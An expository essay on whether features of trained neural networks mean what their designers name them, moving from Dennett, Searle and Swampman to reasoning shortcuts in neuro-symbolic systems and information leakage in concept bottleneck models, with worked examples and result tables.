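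The two sides disagree about a thought experiment of Dennett's, in which a man called Jones is sent to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Only trained biologists can tell the two animals apart. When Jones looks at a schmorse, he either wrongly believes that he sees a horse or correctly believes that he sees a schmorse. Searle, Fodor and Dretske would say that there is a fact about which belief he has, however hard it may be to discover. Dennett thinks that Jones is in the same position as the drinks machine. Saul Kripke expressed the opposing intuition when he wrote that whether a machine malfunctions depends on what its designer intended, but that it would be bizarre for people to have only indirect access to what they themselves mean by "plus".

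Dennett replies with a story about a person who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating until 2401. The person builds a robot to carry the hibernation capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and form alliances with other robots, and it may end up pursuing projects that its builder would have forbidden. In Searle's view, the robot's states have only the meaning they borrow from the builder's purpose. Dennett argues that natural selection built human bodies in a comparable way, as machines that preserve genes, so if the robot's meaning is borrowed, ours is too.

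Dennett admits that the comparison is not exact. An engineer planned the robot, but natural selection has no plans and represents nothing. An opponent can therefore say that people's meanings are not derived, because there was no designer whose meanings they could be derived from. Dennett replies that selection still favours a design for one reason rather than another, and that this is enough to support talk of functions. That reply will satisfy only people who already accept that functions can produce meanings.

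The question about features does not depend on who is right. If unit 12's meaning is borrowed, the possible sources include the engineer, the riding school and the researcher who typed the label. The doctrine of borrowed meaning has no rule for choosing between them when they disagree, so it gives the designer no special authority.

Dretske, who largely sided with Searle about computers, made an exception that fits trained networks well. He told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could acquire original meaning, though it could not have any when it was first made. Its engineers only assign it functions, but its states might gain functions of their own as it learns. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when that meaning is fixed. Artificial networks often have something like this line, because the engineer stops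 training and leaves the weights alone. However, she chooses when to stop, often for reasons of cost, and can resume training later.

### Swampman

Dretske's exception makes meaning depend on a system's past. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014) begins with the best-known test of that idea, a 1987 passage by Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, called Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds it makes: "it can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place".

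Many philosophers instead reject any theory on which Swampman's inner states mean nothing, because he finds his way to the kitchen and answers questions sensibly. Rosa Cao, a philosopher who works on representation, notes that theories based on history are also hard to reconcile with scientific practice, since psychologists and neuroscientists freely posit representations to explain how a system works now.

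*What Really Lives in the Swamp* describes a defence that many philosophers consider conclusive. Scientific categories need not follow appearances. Swampman looks human but does not belong to *Homo sapiens*, because its members must have human ancestors. His inner states might likewise resemble representations without being representations. This defence shows that the intuition about Swampman cannot refute the theory, but it does not explain why representation should require a history.

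One reason to include history in an account of meaning is that without it, it is hard to say what would count as an error. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a causal link between an internal state and the world is not enough for meaning, even if the system exploits the link, and that philosophers add history partly to fill this gap. Suppose a disk fault writes random numbers that happen to match the weights of the trained gate network. The accidental network opens the gate for horses and occasionally for a donkey. When the trained network opens for a donkey, its response goes against the labels that shaped it, but no labels shaped the accidental network, so its response has nothing to go against. A different fault might have produced a network that opened for donkeys and occasionally for a horse, and we would have just as much reason to say that it was working properly.

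Shea holds that Swampman would acquire meanings by learning from feedback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled meanings when lightning creates him, and gains them only once he has stable patterns of success and failure. He needs only a short history for this, not ancestors or a designer. If Shea is right, a state can have a meaning without anyone having intended it to.

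Unlike Swampman, the accidental gate network cannot learn from feedback, because its weights are fixed. Its features could acquire meaning only if somebody trained it further or adopted it for a job, as the franchise holder adopted the drinks machine. An ordinary copy of a trained network does not raise the same problem, because people copy the weights of networks that have worked.

### What the designer chooses in training

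If a feature's meaning depends on its history, it matters how much of that history the designer controls. She chooses the data, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but rarely an individual feature. *The Concept of Representation in ML* attributes much of the success of modern networks to their learning useful internal representations from training signals instead of relying on hand-crafted ones. For instance, the early layers of a network trained to classify photographs may learn to detect edges even though nobody specified edge detectors.

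This weakens the claim that the designer is the maker of a feature. She made the network in the sense that she arranged for it to exist, but her relation to unit 12 is more like that of a chameleon's colour-changing mechanism to a particular shade of brown. In this example from Millikan, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mechanism has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so even a shade no chameleon has worn before has the function of hiding this chameleon here. Training has the function of reducing error, so by the same reasoning unit 12 has the function of helping to reduce error on these photographs. That function comes from the engineer's purposes, but it involves horses only if the photographs and labels make horses relevant.

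Facts about training play the role for neural networks that evolution plays for animals. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) argues that a person's internal computation does not fix meaning by itself. In its example, human visual experiences represent faces partly because our ancestors' survival depended on recognising social cues. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It counts an output as a success if, during training, outputs of that kind helped create or reinforce the model's tendency to produce them.

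The standard of success for a language model may change between stages of training. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives part of a text, and training adjusts its weights so that it predicts the rest better. Many models then go through fine-tuning, in which a separate network, trained on people's preferences between answers, scores what the model writes. A company might want a truthful assistant throughout, but pre-training reinforces accurate prediction even when the text is false, and fine-tuning reinforces high scores.

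### Intention, selection and present use

What a feature is for could mean what its designer intended, what training selected it to do, or what the readout uses it for now. These often coincide, so people seldom need to separate them. Teleosemantics bases a feature's meaning on what training selected it to do, while use accounts base it on what the readout does with it now.

What a designer intends a unit to detect, what it learns to detect and what it is later used for can all differ. Suppose the engineer wants unit 12 to detect horses and asks an assistant to label the training photographs. The assistant misunderstands and marks "horse" on every picture that contains a saddle, including pictures of saddled mules and of saddles on racks. He leaves horses without saddles unmarked. The unit therefore learns to detect saddles, and does so very well. The school later disconnects the gate and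 links unit 12 to its billing program, which charges for a riding lesson each time the unit activates. This works on most days, because most saddles that pass the camera have a paying pupil on them.

The table shows whether unit 12 is right or wrong in each of five scenes, depending on which of the three fixes its meaning. When the unit is inactive, it counts as representing the thing in question as absent.

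| Scene | Unit 12 | Intention: "horse" | Selection: "saddle" | Present use: "lesson" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil rides past on a saddled horse | Active | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A groom leads a saddled horse to the blacksmith | Active | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Someone leaves a saddle on the fence | Active | Error | Correct | Error |
| A loose horse without a saddle wanders past | Inactive | Error | Correct | Correct |
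| Someone leaves a leather coat on the fence in fog | Active | Error | Error | Error |

"Horse", the meaning the engineer intended, is the weakest candidate for what the unit means. She never checked the labels, so her idea of a horse had no influence on which photographs led to a penalty. "Saddle" explains the unit's weights and best predicts when it will next be active. "Lesson" explains why the school keeps the network running and why a customer might complain about a bill.

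The table leaves out the facts that determine whether the unit has come to mean "lesson" or the school is merely using a saddle detector to count lessons. If the owner connected the first output that seemed to work, the unit resembles Eaton's example of a fork, which is still a fork when someone uses it to scrape burnt pans. If the school compared several units, picked unit 12 because it tracked lessons best and installed copies at its other stables for that reason, the case is closer to the basset hound's ears, because people have selected the unit for a second job without changing any of its weights.

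The engineer could have given her intention more influence by checking the labels and adding pictures of unsaddled horses and of saddles on their own. The network would then have avoided penalties by detecting horses, so training would have favoured the meaning she intended. But an engineer who had prepared the same pictures and labels for some other purpose would have ended up with the same unit.

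## Features named before training that learn a different meaning

Labelling thousands of pictures is slow, so a designer may hope to express her intention through rules instead. The rule for the horse-and-rider gate was too simple to do this because it treated units 12 and 13 alike. More complex rules might do better, and researchers have worked out by how much.

In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network called the concept extractor turns an input into values for named concepts, and the designer's logical rules turn those values into an answer. The rules might be traffic laws, which the system then follows by construction. Only the final answers are labeled in the training data, so the network has to learn the concepts from those answers alone.

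DeepProbLog is one such system. For an input *x*, its extractor gives a probability to every combination *c* of concept values. The system then adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to a given answer *y*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over every *c* for which the rules give *y*.

Suppose a self-driving car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and the correct answer for a picture is "stop". If the extractor gives 0.6 to "red light only", 0.3 to "pedestrian only" and 0.1 to "neither", the probability of "stop" is 0.9. Training pushes the remaining 0.1 toward zero. The error is the same however the 0.9 is divided between the red light and the pedestrian, so it provides no signal for correcting that division.

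### Red lights and pedestrians

The car example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), the first detailed analysis of this problem. If the extractor outputs "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian", the car still stops and goes correctly in every scene. Extra training pictures would not help, because the system makes no mistakes on them.

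Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the system fits the training answers as well as any system could, but its concepts do not match the true ones. In symbols, let *g* be the true concept values in a scene, α(*g*) the values that the extractor reports, and β(*c*) the answer that the rules give for values *c*. The extractor has learned a shortcut if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data,

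while α(*g*) differs from *g* for at least one of them. Relabelling the concepts leaves every training answer unchanged.

This lets us count the shortcuts. The car can meet four kinds of scene: a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. It should stop in the first three. For each of those, the extractor can output any of the same three combinations and the car will still stop. For a clear road, it must output "neither". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 possible maps from true values to output values, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The count assumes that a picture determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the answer.

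A shortcut becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the learned concepts in a different task. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the extractor to an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian were in the road, the extractor would detect a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance would drive on. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) uses a similar example of an emergency vehicle to argue that a correct answer does not prove that a system interprets its symbols as the user does.

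It would be odd to call the "red light" unit's response to pedestrians a misfire, because pedestrians were in the training pictures and responding to them produced the right answer each time. In the disjunction problem, by contrast, the cow at night was a rare accident. Only the unit's name supports the meaning "red light", while selection during training and present use both support "red light or pedestrian".

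Someone writing a program to add two digits might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. If a network has to learn what those symbols detect from the sums alone, it may use the first ten for the right digit. People still tend to trust the names because a symbol in ordinary logic programming means what the programmer decides, according to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

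### Counting the maps that fit

Biased training data can produce shortcuts, as the source tags on the horse photographs did for ordinary classifiers. But shortcuts can also arise when the data contain every possible case. Marconato and colleagues show this with three bits and a rule that gives the parity of their sum, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The training set contains all eight combinations, four with parity 0 (000, 011, 101 and 110) and four with parity 1.

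An extractor that reads the three bits together can report any combination with the right parity. It has four choices for each of eight inputs, which makes 4⁸ = 65,536 maps that fit all the data. Restricting the extractor reduces the number:

| Restriction on the extractor | Maps that fit all eight cases | Shortcuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 65,535 |
| Different inputs must give different reports | 576 | 575 |
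| A separate map for each bit | 4 | 3 |
| One map shared by all three bits | 1 | 0 |

With the second restriction, the extractor can only reorder the four combinations within each parity group, which it can do in 24 × 24 ways. With a separate map for each bit, it must copy or flip each one, because ignoring a bit would lose the parity. Flipping one bit or all three would change the parity, so it can only copy all three or flip any two. If all the bits share a map, it has to flip all of them or none, and only copying gives the right answers.

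Marconato and colleagues then trained networks on this task, feeding them the true bits rather than pictures. They used DeepProbLog and two methods that penalise networks for breaking the rules during training, semantic loss and logic tensor networks. For each method, they kept 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly, and all 30 had learned a shortcut. When they added a restriction they call disentanglement, the share fell to 0.

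The main text defines disentanglement as making each reported concept depend only on its own true concept. This allows a separate map for each concept, which leaves three shortcuts. However, the appendix describes the restricted network as a linear layer with one weight and one bias, and its proof uses the same map for every bit. The drop to zero shortcuts therefore applies to a single shared map, which is a stronger restriction than the definition requires.

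Sharing a map also prevents shortcuts in sums of handwritten digits. When a network read both digits together, between 82.9 and 100 per cent of models learned a shortcut, depending on the method, even though the training data covered all 100 pairs. A model could, for instance, read 3 and 5 as 4 and 4, which have the same sum. No model learned a shortcut when the same network read each digit separately. A 7 is then read the same way in either position, and since the readings of two 7s must add up to 14, each must be 7.

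Designers can use this restriction because each digit comes as a separate image and both images show the same kind of thing. A red light and a pedestrian appear in one image and look nothing alike, so a designer can't simply apply one small network to each.

### Digit sums and driving scenes

Shared maps stop being enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In another experiment, Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Ignoring order, the sums were 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8, and 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9. Both maps in this table give the right total for all of them:

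| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A map that uses three digits | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A map that shifts by five | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both maps misread every digit. The first turns 4+8 into 6+6 and the second turns it into 9+3, so both still get 12. But they fail on pairs outside the training set, such as 1+2, which comes out as 8 with the first and 13 with the second. Marconato and colleagues count 49 maps that fit the data, but the equations they list have only 36 solutions in the digits 0 to 9, because each of the six solutions for the even digits can be combined with any of the six for the odd digits.

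The trained networks did about as badly as these maps suggest. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Semantic loss scored 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits. It predicts the sum with an extra small network, so its digits need not add up to its answer. Logic tensor networks lack this extra network and scored 98.1 for the sums and 0.3 for the digits. In the example the paper shows, they used only three digits.

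These tasks are artificial, so Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on frames from real driving videos. The system had to predict four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) through 21 concepts such as "green light", "road clear" and "rider". They counted 280 combinations of concept values compatible with "stop". When trained only on actions, the system scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained. Adding concept labels to the training raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

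Because the action score fell, a developer who compares the two systems only by their actions will pick the one whose concepts match their names less closely. The improved concepts were still far from perfect, partly because the human labels were poor. In many frames where turning left was correct, annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify the turn.

### When training also learns the rules

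In the cases so far, the rules that turn concepts into answers were fixed. An ordinary concept bottleneck model learns these rules during training, so they too can differ from what its designers intended. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for when a model gives the right training answers but its concepts, rules or both differ from the intended ones.

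In their main example, the task is to determine whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. A network can fit them by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first. This correctly gives 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third. For an even digit followed by an odd one, which is missing from the training data, it gives −1 instead of 1.

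Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on these pairs and tested it on even–odd ones. They could label the digits, and they could also train the readout directly by giving it true digits with the right answers. The scores now run from 0 to 1:

| Digit labels | Direct training of the readout | Answers on familiar kinds of pair | Answers on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
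| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is much worse than guessing, as one would expect if the network consistently applied a wrong rule. Labelling every digit fixed only part of the problem, because a readout can learn a wrong rule from correct concepts. Only full supervision of both the concepts and the readout produced good answers on the unseen pairs. Even then, the readout scored just 0.69 on those pairs when given the true digits, and results varied widely between runs.

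Learning the rules also increases the number of shortcuts. For a version of the parity task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 63 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 111,000 when it is learned. This increase makes the danger look greater than it is, because most of the 111,000 differ only in how the readout would treat concept values that the extractor never outputs. Without these duplicates, there are about 127.

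When nobody supplies rules or concept labels, the units have no names during training. It would be unreasonable to count a network as wrong because its horse unit happens to be number 13 instead of number 12. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its concepts are correct up to reordering and invertible recoding, and its readout undoes those changes. Formally,

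α(*g*) = ψ(*Pg*) and β(*c*) = β\*(*P*⁻¹ψ⁻¹(*c*)),

where *P* reorders the concepts, ψ recodes the values of each one separately without merging any, and β\* is the correct rule. A unit that is active when there is *no* horse would pass, provided the readout takes the reversal into account. The "red light or pedestrian" unit would fail, since no reordering or recoding can separate what it has merged.

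By this definition, the riding-school gate has the intended semantics even if unit 12 detects riders and unit 13 detects horses. If the names are fixed, the same network has learned a shortcut, because the engineer has already labelled unit 12 "horse". The two standards differ only in whether a misplaced label counts as an error. When the rules are learned, researchers label the units afterwards by matching each one to the human annotations it fits best.

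The definition measures meaning by agreement with those annotations, so it takes for granted that the annotators' concepts are the right ones. Within that limit, Bortolotti and colleagues prove an identifiability theorem, which gives conditions under which good answers guarantee good concepts. It makes three assumptions:

- Each input determines the true concept values without ambiguity.
- The true concept values determine the answer.
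- The readout is never more confident when the extractor divides its probability between two combinations with different answers than when it commits to one of them.

The theorem first considers deterministic solutions, which always turn the same true values into the same reported values and the same reported values into the same answer. There are finitely many, so one can count them. If none is a joint shortcut, then every model that fits the answers as well as possible has the intended semantics, including models that report probabilities. The proof mixes a correct solution with a wrong one. The wrong one must give a different answer for at least one training case, and by the third assumption the mixture is less confident there, so it no longer fits as well as possible. Without that assumption, an extractor might convey the answer through the exact probabilities it reports, a form of leakage.

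Adding two digits meets the theorem's main condition when a single network reads each digit separately and the training data cover all pairs. In that setting, the bottleneck model scored 0.98 for sums, 0.99 for digits and 1.00 for the rule. When the task was parity instead of the sum, no tested system scored above 0.49 for the digits, even with every pair in the training data. One system had the correct rule from the start and scored 0.43. The theorem therefore describes a real difference between tasks, but it helps only designers whose task has no shortcuts.

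### Remedies that narrow the choice

A designer can check whether her rules allow shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this check as a constraint puzzle. In their example, four outputs must stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, and seven of them are wrong. Requiring the second output to mean 1 leaves two assignments. Takemura and colleagues report four, which is correct only if several outputs may stand for the same digit.

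Their program searches for alternative assignments and, if it finds any, adds constraints until only the intended one remains. It needs explicit rules, so it can't check a network that learns its own rules. Deciding whether a task is free of these shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exist. Checking only swaps between two concepts can miss shortcuts, because some rules allow only rotations in which three or more concepts trade places.

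Extra rules prevent unintended meanings when they rule out the wrong readings that the existing rules allow. Suppose a network learns to read the digits 0 to 4 from the sums 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The first two sums settle 0 and 1, but the network can still read 2 as 2, 3 or 4 and adjust its readings of 3 and 4 to match. Adding 0+2=2 leaves only the correct reading. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this by adding these sums step by step to remove wrong readings.

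Training on a second task can also rule out unintended meanings. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. These sums also come out right if a network reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. All three methods scored about 0 for the digits. The wrong reading fails at multiplication, since it makes 0 × 2 equal 1. Networks that had to give both the sum and the product scored between 98.3 and 99.8 for the digits. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts and rules out the wrong readings the first task allows.

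Some less demanding remedies add a general preference to the training objective. A reconstruction penalty requires the system to rebuild the input from its concepts, which discourages it from giving different digits the same reading. This penalty rules out the three-digit map above but not the shift by five, which keeps all ten digits distinct. In the parity task, it would reduce 65,536 maps to 576. Entropy maximisation encourages the extractor to use all concept values about equally often, which the shift by five also does. With 16 training pairs, reconstruction alone left the digit score at 0.1 or below for all three methods. Entropy maximisation alone helped only logic tensor networks, whose score rose to 53.9.

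Concept labels give the missing information directly, and in principle a few can be enough. The equations for the 16 digit pairs have only one solution once the readings of 4 and 9 are fixed. Yet when Marconato and colleagues labelled just those two digits, the digit score stayed near zero for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks and reached only 21.5 for semantic loss. Training can therefore miss the best solution even when there is only one. Adding entropy maximisation to the two labels raised the scores to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for logic tensor networks, but only to 41.5 for semantic loss, probably because its additional network can compensate for wrong digits.

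More recent methods achieve better results with few labels by using what the inputs look like. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with even and odd digit pairs, and from 25 to 94 per cent on the Kand-Logic task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that a single image can help this much because it shows what the concept looks like, so an assignment has to match that appearance as well as the answers. This depends on examples of a concept resembling one another, as handwritten sevens do. Obstacles are harder because they include things that look as different as a fallen branch and a parked lorry.

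Background knowledge about which concepts go together can also help. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found improvements only where that knowledge resolved an ambiguity the answers had left. The same condition explains the successes and failures above. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues still describe finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling as an open problem.

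The remedies work poorly when the rules are learned. In a task on the parity of digit sums, Bortolotti and colleagues found that concept labels improved the scores, but that adding reconstruction, entropy maximisation or contrastive learning did not further improve the concepts or the rule. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to treat altered versions of one image alike, stopped the network from merging different digits but gave it no information about which digit was which.

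### Spreading belief over the candidate meanings

When the training data can't settle what a concept means, a system could indicate that uncertainty. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, argue that it should divide its probability equally among the readings consistent with the training answers. For the car, any scene that calls for stopping has three such readings: red light only, pedestrian only, and both. Each would get a third, so the probability of a pedestrian would be two-thirds whether or not anyone was in the road. An ambulance with this extractor could stop for a possible pedestrian, but it would also stop at every red light where the crossing was empty.

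Most neuro-symbolic systems cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because they give each concept an independent probability. Suppose a system gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each to represent uncertainty between "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Multiplying the probabilities gives a 0.25 chance of "neither", which the rule maps to "go". Training penalises the probability placed on "go", and the system can avoid the penalty by assigning all the probability to one reading, with no evidence that it is the right one.

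There are several ways around this. An ensemble method called BEARS trains several extractors and pushes them towards different readings, so that their disagreement shows which concepts are uncertain. A diffusion model can represent combinations directly, including "one or the other, but not neither". Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf need only one trained extractor. They work out from the rules which relabellings leave every answer unchanged, apply each one to the extractor's output and average the results. The answers stay the same, and on digit tasks the resulting probabilities were better calibrated than the ensemble's, meaning they more closely matched how often the readings were right. The calculation is exact only if the data are symmetrical under those relabellings.

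The ensemble does worse when the model must also learn the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues adapted BEARS by letting the first extractor learn a rule, freezing that rule and training the other extractors to use it. On predicting the parity of digit sums, the ensemble scored 0.99 for answers, 0.30 for digits and 0.36 for the rule. Disagreement among the extractors can show that the concepts' meanings are uncertain under the first extractor's rule, but it can't show that the rule is wrong, because every extractor uses the same one.

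## Named features that carry information beyond their name

Named features can carry information beyond what their names cover, even when the designer labels every concept correctly and the network predicts them all correctly. Researchers call this leakage when the readout can use the extra information.

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced their current form. One model in the paper grades arthritis in knee x-rays. An image network *g* turns an x-ray into ten numbers for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and a small readout *f* turns those numbers into a grade. A radiologist can look at the ten numbers to see why the model gave that grade, and overwrite any she thinks wrong. Another identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes,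 such as wing colour.

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent:** *g* learns from the concept labels, and *f* learns from the true concept values. The two parts only meet after training.
- **Sequential:** *g* learns from the concept labels as before, and *f* then learns from *g*'s outputs.
- **Joint:** *g* and *f* learn together, minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

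In joint training, mistakes in the final answer also change the weights of *g*. Koh and colleagues described this as letting the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its predictions. The joint model misidentified the species of 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 24.0 per cent for the independent model and 24.3 per cent for the sequential one. All three got about 3 per cent of the attributes wrong, so better recognition of the attributes can hardly explain the difference.

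### A unit that is right every time

Suppose the riding school wants to tell horses from donkeys, and the engineer builds a bottleneck with a single unit, "hooves". Half the photographs show horses and half show donkeys, all with visible hooves. After joint training, the unit outputs 0.9 for horses and 0.7 for donkeys. The engineer counts any output above 0.5 as "present", so she correctly reads "hooves present" for both animals. The readout classifies outputs above 0.8 as "horse" and lower ones as "donkey". It is also correct every time, even though the presence of hooves doesn't distinguish the two animals.

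The network identifies the concept correctly in every photograph, unlike in a reasoning shortcut. The extra information is in the difference between two numbers that the engineer interprets the same way.

Training favours the gap because it reduces total error. A common measure of concept error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the unit gives to the correct label. This error is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 0.36 for 0.7, an average of 0.23. Without the gap, the readout could only guess, and its average answer error by the same measure would be ln 2, or 0.69. When λ is 1, the gap therefore removes about three times as much error as it adds. A larger λ increases the penalty for the gap, but training can shrink the gap to, say, 0.98 and 0.99 and make the readout more sensitive.

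### The findings of 2021

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a readout given that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the readout's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 of a grade, while the joint model's was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to its error of 0.42 with all ten concepts. A single unit, whatever its name, therefore carried nearly all the information the joint model needed. The independent and sequential models did about as badly as the readout, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

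Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each unit in the bird models. The "leg colour" unit did not depend on the legs in particular, even in the independent model, though they warn that such maps may be unreliable here. The training labels may explain the result. Koh and colleagues had given all the training birds of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could get the leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of its body.

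Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that named units can leak extra information even when they are not trained jointly with the readout that uses them. They trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both units was always "no". They then froze the units and trained a readout to tell odd digits from even ones using only the units' outputs. If the outputs had carried no extra information, the readout would have been right half the time, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

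The extra information comes from how far each input lies from the unit's dividing line. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with points in four clusters, at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point lies above zero. The clusters alternate between class A and class B, so the concept does not help to identify the class. But the unit's output rises smoothly with height, so each cluster has its own range of values. A readout that used these values identified the class 85.6 per cent of the time. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 reduced this to 49.5 per cent.

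Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had named units for only two of the numbers. They scored models by the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the true signs of those two numbers scored 0.875. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, and each of its two units predicted the sign of the third number with a score of about 0.75. Adding a third, unnamed unit did not solve the problem, because training did not reliably put the missing concept there.

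### Measuring the surplus

These experiments detected leakage by building tasks in which the true concepts could not give the answer. More recent work measures it with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms. In leakage about the task, a unit reveals more about the answer than its true concept does. For a unit's output *ĉ*, its true concept *c* and the answer *y*, the score is

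max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

In the donkey example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the animal and the unit's output gives 1 bit. There was 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the score is 1, the maximum. Leakage between concepts occurs when two units give more information about each other than their true concepts do. If the engineer added a unit for long ears, the "hooves" unit would give a lot of information about the new unit, because the "hooves" output is lower for donkeys.

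Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead measure how much information the units add about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide. They estimate this by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with another trained on the true concepts plus the units' outputs. Once "long ears" is among the named concepts, the true concepts already identify the donkeys, so this measure is zero. Parisini and colleagues' score still counts the gap in the "hooves" unit as leakage, which makes it more useful for checking whether that particular unit matches its name.

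*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage more simply, as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. The difference is 50 percentage points for the original donkey network. This measure can't detect leakage when the true concepts are enough for perfect accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy does not always reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-drawn images of solid shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both got every concept and answer right. When the true concept values replaced the units' outputs, the first model was as accurate as a readout trained on the true values, while the second was 67.4 percentage points less accurate than that readout.

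Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a readout too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, even though the concepts were complete. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum can't express, joint training can encode that combination in the units instead.

### Concept labels from a foundation model

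Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so some developers get the labels from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way. The tasks included classifying celebrity faces as male or female from 39 other attributes and identifying birds. To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most related to the answer and tried to predict the answer from the first one, the first two, and so on. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much better the units' outputs predicted the answer than the true concepts did. The scores for answers and concepts are also best at 1.

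| Task | Source of concept labels | Answers | Concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Human annotators | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

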